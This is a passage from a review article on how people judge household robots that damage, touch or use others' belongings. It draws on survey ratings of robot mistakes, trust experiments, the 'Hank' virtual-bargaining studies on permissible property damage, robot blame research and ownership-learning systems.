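| Bumps into a table and smashes a beautiful vase | 3.90 | 3.43–4.37 |
| Brings you the rubbish during dinner with friends | 3.34 | 2.87–3.81 |
| Changes the channel during your favourite show | 2.98 | 2.51–3.45 |
| Shows you the news on a screen that faces away | 2.96 | 2.48–3.44 |
| Puts your drink on the far side of the table | 2.56 | 2.11–3.01 |
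| Brings the wrong puzzle piece | 2.56 | 2.14–2.98 |

Participants rated ordinary damage to objects around the middle of the scale, with the T-shirt, the carpet and the vase averaging 4.1. The three mistakes that most plainly endanger a person or an animal (the cooker, the hamster and the tablet) averaged 5.5. The breach of privacy, in which the robot repeats a secret, scored 6.1. Participants considered it a much bigger mistake than smashing the vase, and the intervals for the two are more than a point apart, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

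Han and colleagues found that vision-language models neglect privacy, which is worrying given Rossi's results. The two studies used different scenes and questions, and telling a visitor a secret is quite different from opening a housemate's box. Still, a robot that never breaks anything but is careless with private matters would do badly on what Rossi's participants cared about most.

The vase and the carpet received similar mean ratings, 3.90 and 4.08, so the simulation's equal penalties for a vase and a rug look reasonable, at least as an average. But individual ratings of the vase ranged from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.69 points.

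Some of the rankings don't seem to reflect harm. Getting an orange instead of coffee harms nobody, yet it scored about the same as a ruined carpet. Putting food in the washing machine scored almost as high as leaving the cooker on. People may have pictured a broken machine, or they may have been alarmed that the robot couldn't tell a washing machine from a bin. The scale ran from "small error" to "big error", so people could judge how badly the robot misunderstood its task as well as how much harm it caused. Putting a phone in a toaster is a serious misunderstanding, an expensive loss and a fire risk, and its rating of 6.18 doesn't show how much each contributed.

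Of the 27 participants who chose to write down their own examples of small and big errors, 60% said that small errors are ones that can be reversed and that the robot can deal with itself. Saisubramanian and colleagues draw a similar line in their classification of side effects, where a broken vase is the standard example of irreversible damage and a mark on a wall can be painted over. Consistent with that rule, the vase scored well above the drink on the wrong side of the table. However, it did not score above the orange, even though the robot could simply take the orange away again.

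One explanation is that people can buy another vase. The questionnaire described the vase as beautiful but didn't include its price or whether it was an heirloom. One participant wanted to know the robot's price instead, because she would be less forgiving of an expensive one. This suggests that tolerance measured for a cheap vacuum may not apply to a humanoid that costs as much as a car.

Rossi and colleagues found no relation between the ratings and people's age or gender. Their sample had 32 men and 18 women, so they could have missed small or moderate differences.

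The researchers then used the same ratings in an online experiment on trust. They showed 200 people a storyboard of a robot called Jace carrying out ten tasks, and analysed the responses of the 154 who had paid attention. Some participants saw no mistakes, some saw six small ones, some saw six big ones, and the rest saw three small ones followed by three big ones, or the reverse. A fire then broke out in the storyboard's kitchen, and each participant decided whether to leave it to Jace. Most people who had seen only small mistakes wanted to fight the fire with the robot. A large majority of those who had seen six big mistakes did not trust it to deal with the fire.

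The size of a robot's mistake affects what people will let it do next. But the big mistakes in the experiment included the hamster and the toaster, and no group saw only broken belongings, so the experiment can't show how much trust people would have lost over a smashed vase.

### Trusting a robot with a favourite mug

People can also say in advance which objects they want a robot to handle. Their answers are closer to what a designer needs than ratings of damage after the event, because the robot needs instructions on what to leave alone before it picks anything up.

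In *Effects of Robot Capability on User Acceptance* (2013), Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 16 people in the United States two videos of a robot called HERB heating a meal in a microwave. In one video, HERB moved slowly, made extra movements to work out where it was, and took almost five minutes. In the other, it took less than a minute. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want each robot to do various jobs.

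The researchers varied how easily something could go wrong by comparing bringing a mug of coffee with bringing a refreshment from the refrigerator. They varied how much the object mattered by comparing an ordinary mug with the person's favourite mug. People were less willing to hand over the riskier or more precious item to the robot, and both differences were statistically significant. Some said they feared the robot would make a mess or break their favourite mug.

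The mug comparison changes only the object's value to its owner, while the job and the physical risk stay the same. It suggests that a robot can't work out how careful to be from an object's shape and material, since a chipped mug from a petrol station may be the one that nobody else is allowed to touch. The coffee comparison is harder to interpret because hot coffee can also burn someone.

Speed made less difference than one might expect. The fast robot averaged 3.21 and the slow one 2.98. A few people found the fast robot less reassuring, including one who worried that it would spill coffee because it moved so quickly. Shortening delivery times could therefore make a robot less welcome, even if it never spills anything.

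This was a pilot with 16 participants, and Cha and colleagues point out a flaw in the measure. People can give a low rating because they expect the robot to break their things or because they like doing the task themselves. One participant trusted the robot well enough but would rather do their own laundry.

### When the damage happens in front of people

All of these answers concern imagined damage or imagined tasks. People might be more or less forgiving when a robot has just damaged something they own than they are on a questionnaire.

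In *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, Morales, Carter and colleagues tested how people react in person to a robot's failures. They put 64 people, one at a time, across a table from Baxter, a red industrial robot larger than most adults, and told them the study was about robots in grocery shops. Baxter packed 11 items into a bag and failed at three of them.

One failure damaged property. Baxter audibly crushed a small bag of potato chips in front of half the participants and pushed a full grocery bag off the table in front of the other half. Another failure seemed to threaten the participant: Baxter either threw a foam potato over the person's left shoulder or swung its arm wildly while holding a cereal box. In the remaining failure, the robot tried and failed to pick up a small cereal box, and the researchers recorded whether the person reached in to help.

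Of the 32 participants who got this chance to help before seeing the other failures, 26 took it (81%), compared with 19 of the 32 who got it at the end, after the threat and the damage (59%). Morales and colleagues tested only for a fall in helping, and the result was just significant (p = 0.0497). A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. The fall is probably real, but 64 people are too few to be confident of it.

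The more serious problem is that everyone in the second group had seen both the threat and the damage. No group saw only property damage before having the chance to help, so the fall from 81% to 59% can't be attributed to the groceries. Fear would explain it equally well. One participant was wary of getting within the arm's reach and ready to dodge "any more projectiles", and 53 of the 64 participants visibly moved away when the robot threatened them.

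Among the 32 people in the paper who had already seen everything, 12 of the 16 who saw the chips crushed went on to help (75%), compared with 7 of the 16 who saw the whole bag tip over (44%). This would fit the idea that people forgive one ruined item more readily than a floor covered in shopping, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

Trust ratings give somewhat better evidence, because all 64 people answered those questions and the two kinds of threat were equally common in both damage groups. Asked how far they could count on the robot to do its job, people who saw only the chips crushed gave it 6.5 out of 10, and people who saw the bag fall gave it 5.3. Ratings of how predictable it was and how well it would cope in future followed the same pattern. But when Morales and colleagues asked directly how much people trusted the robot, the difference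 was not significant.

This suggests that people treat the amount of damage as evidence of how competent the robot is. They may not have minded the loss itself much, since the groceries weren't theirs. People whose own groceries ended up on the floor might mind it more.

Helping is also an imperfect measure of tolerance, because people can disapprove of what a robot has done and still help it. Seventeen participants said the failures had discouraged them from helping, but 11 of them helped anyway. Another participant was curious about what the robot would do and so did not help.

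Two earlier experiments, summarised by Morales and colleagues, come closer to separating risk to property from risk to people. In 2017, Adubor and colleagues showed staged videos of robot failures and found that viewers' judgements of severity depended closely on the risk to people and much less on the risk to objects. This agrees with Rossi's ranking of the vase and the cooker. In a 2015 study by Salem and colleagues, a robot made mistakes and then gave instructions that put property at risk. Participants rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but still followed its instructions, and were more likely to do so if the damage would be easy to undo.

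So reversibility did affect what people did in that experiment, even though it doesn't closely match the ratings of the vase and the orange. But following an instruction to damage something is different from allowing a robot to damage it. People may follow the instruction because they assume the researchers have thought it through.

### What owners put up with

People who live with a robot have had time to learn what they will tolerate. In *Inferior, Yet Transformative*, a three-week diary study, Hertzum compared householders' experiences of robot vacuums and three types of manual vacuum cleaner. The robots came out worse on practical qualities but changed vacuuming in ways the manual machines did not, largely because they work on their own. The study covered user experience, not damage, but it suggests that owners weigh a robot's faults against the chore it takes away, a tradeoff that a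 survey question about a wet wall leaves out.

Incident reports are another possible source. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects* is a public collection of incidents, each with a description, place and date. It is good for finding harms that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire. But it can't show how much people tolerate, because an owner who wipes a mark off the wall and forgets about it has no reason to report it. It also leaves out days without incidents, so nobody can use it to work out how often a robot does harm.

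### From tolerance to permission

Suppose the robot fetching the glasses from the study breaks the vase beside them. A researcher could ask the owner how bad this is, which measures severity, or whether they would put up with it, which measures tolerance. The researcher could also ask whether the robot was allowed to do what it did. This question is about permissibility, which a norm determines.

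People's ratings of the damage may not match their views on whether the robot should have acted. If the robot reads a housemate's postcard and puts it back exactly where it was, it does no damage, but many people would still say it shouldn't have read it. If it breaks a bathroom lock to reach someone who has collapsed, the damage is considerable, but most people would presumably want it to do so. A designer who treated Rossi's ranking as a list of permissions, with everything below 4 allowed, would build a robot that is allowed to smash vases but not to spill coffee.

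People tolerate things they can't prevent, so tolerance doesn't amount to permission. The respondents who would live with a wet wall and also cover it with a sheet seem to have been in roughly that position. If the robot could have cleaned the floor without wetting the wall, their answers don't justify letting it keep spraying.

The studies also differ in what the robot was doing when the damage happened. Rossi's robot bumps into a table, spills coffee and burns a T-shirt, all by accident, and Baxter's performance looked like a malfunction. Of these studies, the survey about the wet wall comes closest to asking about negative side effects in the strict sense, which exclude malfunctions.

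People care whether a robot fails by accident or on purpose, and they don't always judge which it was as the designer would. Only 17 of the 64 participants in the Baxter study fully believed that the robot's failures were accidents. Another 16 were unsure, and 31 thought the failures were not accidental, many because they suspected (correctly) that they were part of the experiment. But one participant said the robot seemed to be "purposely doing wrong". Another thought the first failure was an accident because the face on Baxter's screen looked sad, but doubted that a later one was because the face looked angry. The researchers did not set out to compare accidents with deliberate damage, so they can't say how much these beliefs affected people's willingness to forgive.

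Damage caused by a robot that plans ahead falls somewhere between accidental and deliberate. Suppose, for example, that reaching straight past a vase to fetch the glasses has a 1 in 200 chance of knocking it over, and that moving the vase first takes 20 seconds. Most owners would probably take the chance on any one trip. But if the robot fetches the glasses every day for two years, it makes 730 trips, and the chance that it breaks at least one vase is 1 − 0.995⁷³⁰, or about 97%. Each breakage would look like an accident, but an owner who would forgive an accident might be much less forgiving after learning that the software had an estimate of the risk and took the faster route every time.

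The ratings above don't show whether people think the robot should have acted as it did, but a researcher could ask this using two versions of a vignette. In one, the robot's arm slips and breaks a vase. In the other, the robot breaks the same vase after calculating the risk and going ahead to save 20 seconds. Ideally, the researcher would ask whether the robot should have done it before revealing whether the vase survived, because people who know that it broke may judge the decision more harshly.

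These studies also leave out the views of everyone except the owner, such as the housemate whose box stands in front of the shelf. Rossi's participants were thinking about "your carpet" and "your t-shirt", and respondents to the survey about water on the wall answered as the robot's users.

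## When is it acceptable to damage or alter someone else's property?

The best evidence on this question comes from experiments about a man called Hank, not about a robot. A stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbor's property, and the neighbor has not agreed to it. Participants judge whether Hank may accept, not how severe or tolerable the damage is. *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) reported the first of these experiments. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the main one more fully and added others.

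### Hank and the stranger

The main experiment had 360 participants, in six groups of 60. Five groups read that the stranger offered Hank cash: $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million. The sixth group read that the stranger would kill Hank's son if Hank refused.

Every participant judged the same ten requests, answering yes or no to whether it would be morally acceptable for Hank to carry out each one. Four of the stranger's requests were to paint the neighbor's mailbox, the outside of the front door, the inside of the front door, or the whole house blue. The other six were to cut down a tree, break all the windows, spill bleach on the lawn, smear dog mess on the front steps, paint over a mural by the neighbor's daughter, or demolish the house.

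The dataset that Jin and colleagues built from this experiment seems to leave out the request involving the tree. Ten requests and six offers make 60 combinations, but the dataset has only 54 vignettes, the number that nine requests would produce. Their appendix describes all ten requests, but their list of what each kind of damage would cost has only nine entries and omits the tree.

People were generally more accepting when the offer was larger or the damage was less severe. Only two of 60 (3.33%) thought Hank could break all the windows for $100. About 8% would let him paint over the daughter's mural for $10,000, while 52 of 60 (86.67%) would let him do it to save his son.

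Offers of money rarely made the act acceptable to most people. A majority approved of it in 11 of the 54 vignettes. Nine of the 54 involve the threat to the son, and the other 45 offer cash. If a majority approved in all nine, it approved in only two of the 45 cash vignettes. Even for the mildest damage and the largest sums, acceptance levelled off at around 60%.

About 60% of participants rejected every request they saw. This percentage seems to cover only the participants who read about cash, since the 2024 analysis counts 123 people who did not reject every request. Some of those who said no may have meant "not without asking", because the vignette gave no reason why Hank couldn't walk next door and ask. The result therefore doesn't establish that most people simply follow the rule against touching other people's property. Later versions made the owner impossible to reach, and in one of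 them about 42% still wanted Hank to refuse.

### What would the neighbor have agreed to?

Levine and colleagues explain the pattern with virtual bargaining, which means judging an act by whether the people affected would have agreed to it if they could have negotiated. The idea began as a theory of coordination. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, proposed that people who cannot talk choose what they would agree to do if they could. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, give the example of an author who hands someone a copy of a new book. The book might be a present or just something to look at, and the two people have to reach the same interpretation without discussing it.

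Applied to Hank, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Hank works out whom the act would affect, which here is the neighbor.
2. He estimates the smallest sum for which the neighbor would willingly let it happen. This is the owner's price.
3. He compares that price with what he would gain.
4. If he would gain more than the price, he could pay the neighbor and still come out ahead. He can assume that the neighbor would have agreed, so he may go ahead, and he then owes the payment.
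5. If he would gain less, no deal is possible and the ordinary rule stands.

Let B be the actor's gain after their own expenses, P the owner's price, and *t* the payment to the owner. The act passes if there is some *t* for which

*t* ≥ P and B − *t* > 0

Such a payment exists exactly when B > P. If the stranger offers $1 million for a job with an owner's price of $70,000, any payment from $70,000 to just under $1 million satisfies both conditions. If the stranger offers only $100, no payment does. In the version with the threat, Hank receives no money, but he would presumably pay anything he had to save his son, so B is very large.

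Real participants don't all switch from no to yes at the same point. The 2018 paper therefore models the probability *p* that a person accepts:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(B − βP)))

Here γ sets how sharply opinion changes as a deal becomes more attractive, and β is an amount added to the price to account for trouble and bad feeling between neighbors. B and P measure how much the money matters to people, which Levine and colleagues calculated by raising the dollar amounts to the power 0.25. On that scale, $1 million counts for only ten times as much as $100.

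The model's predictions correlated very closely with the answers (0.935), but the researchers had tuned the model on those same answers and arbitrarily set the value of the son's life at the equivalent of $20 million. The correlation shows that the formula can describe these judgments compactly, but not that it would predict judgments about a leaking sink.

### Putting a price on a mailbox

To measure the owner's price, the researchers asked 100 other people to imagine that the stranger wanted to damage Hank's own property. These people wrote down the minimum they thought the stranger would have to offer for Hank to agree. So they were guessing what somebody else would want, as Hank has to do with the neighbor. Jin and colleagues list the average answers:

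| What happens to the property | Average owner's price |
|---|---|
| Mailbox painted blue | $800 |
| Outside of the front door painted blue | $1,600 |
| Inside of the front door painted blue | $3,100 |
| Bleach spilled on the lawn | $22,300 |
| All windows broken | $47,200 |
| House painted blue | $69,200 |
| House demolished | $3,958,400 |
| Dog mess smeared on the steps | $10,026,600 |
| Daughter's mural painted over | $10,011,854,500 |

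The figures at the bottom of this table can't be taken literally. Dirty steps are not worse than a demolished house, and a single answer of $1 billion would account for nearly all of the $10 million average. A single answer of $1 trillion would have the same effect on the mural's average.

The answers varied widely, as Levine and colleagues say they should, since some mailboxes are ordinary and others have sentimental value, such as one that somebody's grandfather carved from the pine trees of his childhood home. An average summarizes such data poorly, so the researchers used the 90th percentile, the price that about 90 of the 100 answers do not exceed. They assume that people who don't know the neighbor play safe and pick a price that would satisfy almost anyone.

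Painting the inside of the front door costs about twice as much as painting the outside, even though the paint and the door are the same. An outlier could have caused this difference too. But painting the inside also means opening the door and perhaps going in, so people may have been charging for the intrusion as well as the paint.

### Why a plain rule or a plain sum does not fit

In the experiment, both the offer and the damage affected people's answers. Neither would matter if people followed a strict rule against touching others' property, and only the damage would matter if they followed a softer rule that treats bigger damage as a bigger violation.

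It is harder to rule out the view that Hank may act if the total gain exceeds the total loss. This condition is also B > P, so the two accounts approve exactly the same acts and differ only over whether Hank owes the neighbor anything. Moving money from Hank to the neighbor leaves the total unchanged, so someone who only adds up dollars has no reason to insist on a payment.

Levine and colleagues told participants to assume that Hank had taken the money, then asked how much of it he should give the neighbor who owned the property. Many said half. Other answers rose with the neighbor's price when the offer was large enough to cover it. When the offer was too small, many people gave the neighbor all of the money. These answers are roughly what Hank and the neighbor might agree on if they bargained, with the neighbor demanding either compensation or an equal share.

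A more refined way of adding up benefits gives an extra dollar less weight when it goes to someone who already has more. It would also favor an even split between neighbors of similar wealth. But then Hank should split any windfall with the neighbor, even cash the stranger gave him without asking for anything, and people don't generally think they owe their neighbors half of their good luck. Alternatively, Hank might care about the neighbor and want to cover the loss, but this gives him no reason to hand over half the money.

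A mixture of these two motives could still have produced the answers, so the researchers tested it with a different story. Hank reads in the newspaper that a painting company has mistakenly repainted the house of a woman called Carol. Later that day, the stranger offers him $1 million to paint a randomly chosen house, which turns out to belong to a man called Steve. Hank knows neither of them and cannot reach Steve in time. Of the 163 people who passed the comprehension checks:

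- 42.3% said that the most acceptable thing was to paint the house and give money to Steve alone.
- 41.7% said that Hank should refuse.
- About 10% wanted him to pay both Steve and Carol.
- 3.7% let him keep everything, and 1.8% sent the money to charity.
- Nobody chose to pay Carol alone.

People thought the money should go to Steve, the one person whose agreement Hank would have needed, even though Carol suffered the same harm and giving it to charity would probably do the most good.

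General kindness seems to matter too. In one version of the 2018 experiment, the neighbor's house was painted because of a mix-up, and Hank received $1 million for no reason. The most common answer was again that he should give the neighbor some of the money, but usually just enough to repaint the house, and hardly anyone suggested half. Participants seem to have thought the neighbor deserved an equal share only when Hank made his money by using the neighbor's house.

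The condition B > P does not fit perfectly, though. If people only compared the gain with the price, doubling the price should reduce acceptance about as much as doubling the offer increases it. In the 2024 analysis, the price had about one and a half times the effect of the offer, and about five times the effect among the 123 people who accepted at least one request. Those people cared mainly about what the neighbor would lose, and much less about how much Hank would gain. A robot designer who took the formula literally would probably give too much weight to the benefits of the errand.

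### A neighbor who would say no

People who imagine a negotiation could picture bargaining with either a typical person or the actual neighbor. Levine and colleagues tested this with stories in which the stranger offered $1 million to have the neighbor's house painted blue while the neighbor was on vacation and couldn't be reached. Half the stories described the neighbor as very reasonable and likely to agree, especially if it left him better off. The others described him as very unreasonable, protective of his house, and likely to refuse even if he would gain.

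A first run with 145 usable answers was inconclusive. A second run with 582 found clear evidence that people chose "accept the offer and give some of the money to his neighbor" more often when the neighbor was reasonable. If the two groups were about equal in size, the test statistics for both runs combined imply a gap of a little under 30 percentage points.

The descriptions of the neighbor's character also told participants what he would probably answer, so the result shows that people take a particular owner's likely refusal seriously, even when they think it's unreasonable. Contractualists, the philosophers who base morality on agreement, disagree about whether they should. David Gauthier has each person bargain for their own interests, while T. M. Scanlon asks whether anyone could *reasonably* reject the principle behind an act. A robot built on Scanlon's view could overrule a housemate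 who is absurdly protective of a cardboard box. The participants leaned towards respecting such a person's wishes, and a robot can only do that if it knows whose box it is and what that person is like.

### A cable tie and a leaking pipe

Suppose the robot is alone in the flat and finds water running from a pipe under the sink. The valve is in a cupboard that the housemate has fastened with a cable tie. If nobody closes the valve, the water will do $400 of damage to a floor that belongs to the robot's owner. And suppose that researchers have asked 100 people what they would want for a cut cable tie, and that the 90th percentile is $10, mostly for the nuisance. (All these numbers are invented.)

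Here B is 400 and P is 10, so the robot may cut the tie. Any payment from $10 to just under $400 would leave both people better off. If the water were running towards the housemate's carpet, the price would be zero, since the housemate would gladly lose a cable tie to save the carpet.

But B should be the robot's gain over the best option that leaves the tie alone. If the housemate usually answers messages within five minutes, and five minutes of water does $6 of damage, then cutting the tie immediately instead of asking first gains only $6. This is less than $10, so the robot should send a message. If no answer comes, the rest of the $400 is still at stake, and the robot should cut the tie. Whether the robot should cut the tie immediately can therefore depend on how easily it can reach the housemate.

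Hank pays the neighbor out of his own winnings, but a robot has no money, so it commits its owner to a payment that the owner hasn't agreed to either. This hardly matters for a cable tie, but it would if the robot had to break down the housemate's door.

It is also unclear how much the housemate should get. Many participants thought Hank owed the neighbor half, but $200 for a cable tie sounds absurd. Perhaps people share windfalls differently from savings, or expect housemates to help each other in an emergency. The experiments can't settle this, because the stranger always pays for damage that serves no purpose of Hank's own.

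### Objections

The most obvious objection to relying on hypothetical consent is that the neighbor has not agreed to anything, even if someone sincerely believes they would have. Some participants seem to have shared this objection. In 2018, Levine and colleagues asked 24 people to explain in their own words what Hank should do about the blue house. 74% said he should take the money, and 61% of that group mentioned paying the neighbor before anyone had suggested it. Yet only 43% said there was an ethical way to accept. One participant wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars".

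A defender of virtual bargaining could reply that it was meant to explain how people judge, and that it can do so even if imagined agreements bind nobody. A contractualist would add that imagining the neighbor's answer is a way of taking the neighbor seriously when asking is impossible. Neither reply justifies relying on an imagined answer when the robot could have asked. Whoever imagines the other side's answer can also skew it in their own favor, even without meaning to. Levine and colleagues give the example of someone who decides that the neighbor never liked the lawn anyway and would welcome the bleach. A company that wants its robot to finish tasks quickly would have a similar incentive to assume that owners would accept little compensation for damage.

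Repetition makes this worse. The stranger comes once, and the researchers say the imagined deals concern only the case at hand. But a housemate who would accept $10 for one cable tie might object strongly to living with a machine that cuts, breaks or opens their things whenever it calculates that the benefit outweighs the harm. Property rules also give people confidence that they will find their belongings as they left them, and pricing each act separately doesn't account for that.

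Sentimental value poses a different difficulty because a few owners may value an ordinary object far more than the rest do. Suppose the robot can reach the valve only by breaking a drinking glass. If 95 of 100 owners would accept $3 for such a glass, and the other five would want $1,000 because it belonged to someone they loved, the 90th percentile is $3. A robot using that figure would break the glass to prevent $400 of flood damage. In five of the 100 homes, it would destroy something the owner wouldn't have given up for $400. If the designer chose the 99th percentile instead, the price would be $1,000 and the robot would let the floor flood in all 100 homes. Levine and colleagues found that their results held up with other percentiles, so the choice matters little for explaining the survey, but it can determine whether a robot breaks the glass.

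People also differ in how they judge. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the stakes in Hank's dilemma and fitted a model to each pattern of answers. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reports that about a third of the participants in that study always bargained in this way, a third always followed the rule, and a third followed the rule when little was at stake and bargained when more was. The rule-followers' answers are hard to interpret because some may think the rule applies regardless, while others may expect the neighbor to be furious. Only the second group should change their minds on learning that the neighbor wouldn't care.

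Le Pargneux adds that no experiment has yet shown that people imagine a whole negotiation. They may instead go straight to an arrangement that seems fair, such as splitting the money.

The researchers also made the stories very unusual to prevent people from falling back on a familiar answer. As a result, the smallest offer was $100, and nobody was asked about minor damage such as a chipped mug. There is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond hypothetical stories. Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun ran a lottery game in which players could destroy another player's ticket without permission and receive extra tickets in return. Most people thought it morally best to destroy the ticket and share the extra ones with the player who had lost it. However, lottery tickets are interchangeable and have no sentimental value.

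Finally, everyone in the main experiment lived in the United States. Jin and colleagues say that many cultures share the rule against interfering with other people's property. But people who share the rule can still disagree about its exceptions, or about whether money can make up for breaking it.

### Would people judge a robot as they judge Hank?

None of this is much use to a designer if people hold robots to different standards. The closest evidence comes from dilemmas about lives, not property. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021), participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot could save them, but only by causing the death of another miner. Participants first said whether it was morally permissible to intervene. They then learned what the repairman or robot had decided and rated how much blame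 he or it deserved.

The design comes from an earlier American study by Malle and colleagues, in which 73.5% of participants permitted the robot to act and 65.4% permitted the human. The study had only 127 participants, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. Later American replications found no difference between what people permitted the robot and the human to do.

Komatsu and colleagues then ran the same experiment in both countries at once, with a version in which opening a chute would stop the train. In the United States, 54.8% of participants permitted the robot to open it and 56.8% permitted the human. In Japan, 50.6% permitted the robot and 39.7% permitted the human. The American result gives mild support for applying Hank's data to robots, since those participants were also American. But the American groups had about 200 people each, so the true gap could be around ten points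 in either direction.

When the agent opened the chute, people blamed the robot and the human about equally. When the agent did nothing, they blamed the robot more, giving it an average of 23.7 points on the blame slider and the human 14.3. The pattern was similar in both countries, though the difference was not statistically significant among the Americans alone. Malle and colleagues had found the same pattern in the earlier study, and it has appeared on average across a series of American experiments with more than 3,000 participants. One suggested explanation is that people can easily imagine why a human would hesitate to cause a death, but not why a robot would.

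In the chute experiment, 18.7% of the Japanese participants and 25.1% of the Americans who read about the robot rejected it as a target of moral judgment in at least one answer. Some said that it was only a machine, and others blamed its designers. The researchers excluded these people from the comparisons above, which therefore describe only participants who were willing to judge a robot. Most of the objections came up when people explained their blame ratings, while fewer than 5% of people objected when explaining what the robot was permitted to do. So researchers studying what a household robot may damage will lose fewer answers if they ask whether the robot may do something than if they ask how much it is to blame.

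If the pattern of blame carried over to property, people would blame a robot that let the kitchen flood to spare a cable tie more than a person who did the same. This is a guess, because nobody in the mine owned anything that the robot might break. Hank also differs from a household robot because he gets rich by damaging the neighbor's property, while a robot gains nothing for itself. People might therefore forgive the robot more readily, or they might be stricter because it cannot pay for the damage or be sorry.

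## Which belongings may a robot touch, use or take without asking?

Every request in Hank's story left a mark on the neighbor's property, but a household robot can also wrong someone without marking anything. It might serve the owner's coffee in a housemate's mug and wash it afterwards, move the housemate's shoes off the mat, or finish their milk. It might throw out a newspaper they were keeping, or bring the owner the housemate's reading glasses because the owner's own pair was out of reach.

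These intrusions differ in how easily someone can undo them. The robot can put the mug back on the shelf and someone can replace the milk, but nobody can recover the newspaper once the garbage truck has left. In each case the robot needs to know what the owner allows as well as who the owner is, because many people don't mind others drinking from their mug.

### What small children already know

*Exploring the first possessor bias in children* reports that most children start using possessive words by age two, partly to defend what they are holding. At that age they can also attribute a toy to the person who claims it. By three, according to earlier research summarized in *Who Is the Rightful Owner?*, they can work out that a toy belongs to whoever gives others permission to play with it.

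*Why Children Believe They Are Owned* describes the experiments that come closest to the robot's problem, by Van de Vondervoort and Friedman. Four- to seven-year-olds considered touching someone's property a greater violation than looking at it, and whether touching was acceptable depended on the owner's consent. So children this young already object to someone touching another person's property without consent, even when nothing breaks.

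Adults and preschoolers also share some ideas about how people come to own things. They tend to treat the first person to possess an unowned object as its owner, and they accept that someone can gain ownership of a thing by working on it. By these ideas, two people in a shared flat can both have a claim to the same chair if one found it broken on the street and the other spent a weekend repairing it.

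People can also feel that an object is theirs whether or not they legally own it. Psychologists call this psychological ownership, and according to *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), it grows stronger when people control the object, know it well, put effort into it or even touch it. Someone who has drunk from the same mug every morning for a year may therefore object when a robot hands it to the person who bought it.

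### Flowers from another vase

Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied what people think when a robot can't do exactly what they asked and does something else instead, which the paper calls a repair. They assigned 162 people in the United States to six vignettes, 27 to each. Each person read four versions of their vignette. In one, the robot did nothing and gave no explanation. In the other three, it carried out the same repair, but its explanation ranged from naming the type of conflict to giving reasons for both the conflict and the repair.

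In one vignette, the user tells the robot to fill the dining room vase with flowers from the backyard. The robot can't get outside, so it takes the flowers from the living room vase. In another, the user tells it to clean the kitchen table, but a second user is using the table and has told the robot not to touch it. The robot cleans the counter instead, because the first user usually cleans the counter before dinner.

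People judged the flower repair inappropriate 51.9% of the time and the counter repair 37%. Lee and colleagues present these as shares of participants, but the figures fit 81 responses per vignette, three from each person. The rate was 11% when the robot put groceries on the table because another family member had barred it from the counter, and 65% when it let the dogs out through the back door because it couldn't walk them.

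Participants who objected about the flowers mainly minded the extra work. One pointed out that they would now have to pick more for the living room. Those who objected about the counter disliked that the robot had learned the user's routine without the user's knowledge, which one person called "creepy". But in a vignette where the robot relies on past habits to choose a drink because the user hasn't said which one, only 18% of responses were objections. Perhaps users expect a robot to know their taste when they ask for a drink, but asking for a clean table gives them no reason to think it has been keeping track of the counter.

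Neither complaint was about ownership. In the vignettes, a robot substitutes one household item for another, and nothing suggests that the flowers belonged to anyone but the user. If they had been the housemate's birthday bouquet, more people would presumably have objected, but we can't tell from the study how many.

Its most striking result is that, across all six vignettes, people called the repair appropriate in 47.5% of responses when the robot named only the type of conflict and in 76.5% when it gave all its reasons. The robot's actions were the same in both cases, but everyone saw all the versions, which may have exaggerated the difference by inviting comparison. Vignettes that include the robot's reasons will probably get more permissive answers than those that describe only the act. Explanations also pose a risk for design, because a good one may satisfy the person who made the request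 while the owner of the flowers never hears it.

Only 24.6% of responses approved of the robot doing nothing, but this isn't strong support for acting without asking, because that robot also kept silent about the problem. None of the four versions had the robot stop and ask whether flowers from the living room would do, though asking is the option that matters most for other people's property.

Asking for permission did come up in a second study, in which researchers interviewed 24 people after they had interacted with a physical robot. The researchers wrote new vignettes about three kinds of risk that had troubled people online, and eight people considered each kind.

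| Risk | Called it severe | What people wanted the robot to do | What they wanted it to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 of 8 | Stop and inform the user before going on | The danger, promptly and in detail, so that the user can choose the next step |
| Extra work or cost | 5 of 8 | Go ahead if the consequences are minor, otherwise stop | Little if the stakes are low, more if they are high |
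| Privacy | 4 of 8 | Go ahead within limits that the user set beforehand | The source of the problem, the risks and the robot's response |

Four to seven of the eight people in each group voiced these preferences, so they are ideas for design rather than measurements. People forgave a robot that sorted children's toys wrongly, because most of the tidying was done, but not one that spilled the groceries, which somebody then had to clean up, reorder and pay for. In the privacy example, where the robot had read text messages and listened in on conversations, three people noted that the limits affect the whole household, which might need a joint session to agree on them.

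### How a robot can learn who owns what

A robot that doesn't know which things are the housemate's must either ask about everything or guess. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) built a system that learns who owns an object and what the robot may do with it. They demonstrated it on a Baxter, the same model of robot that crushed the potato chips in the grocery experiment.

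The system stores a probability that each person owns each object, a list of permissions for particular objects, and general rules. A rule forbids an action under certain conditions, for example throwing away an object if it has an owner. The system allows any action that isn't forbidden, although a cautious household might prefer it to forbid any action that isn't explicitly allowed.

It estimates ownership in three ways:

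- It records what people claim ("This is my desk").
- For unclaimed objects, it compares their position, their color and the last time each person handled them with the same facts about claimed objects. A statistical method called kernel logistic regression turns the resemblance into a probability.
- When somebody forbids an action, it uses the rules it already has to infer whether the object has an owner.

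The last step applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

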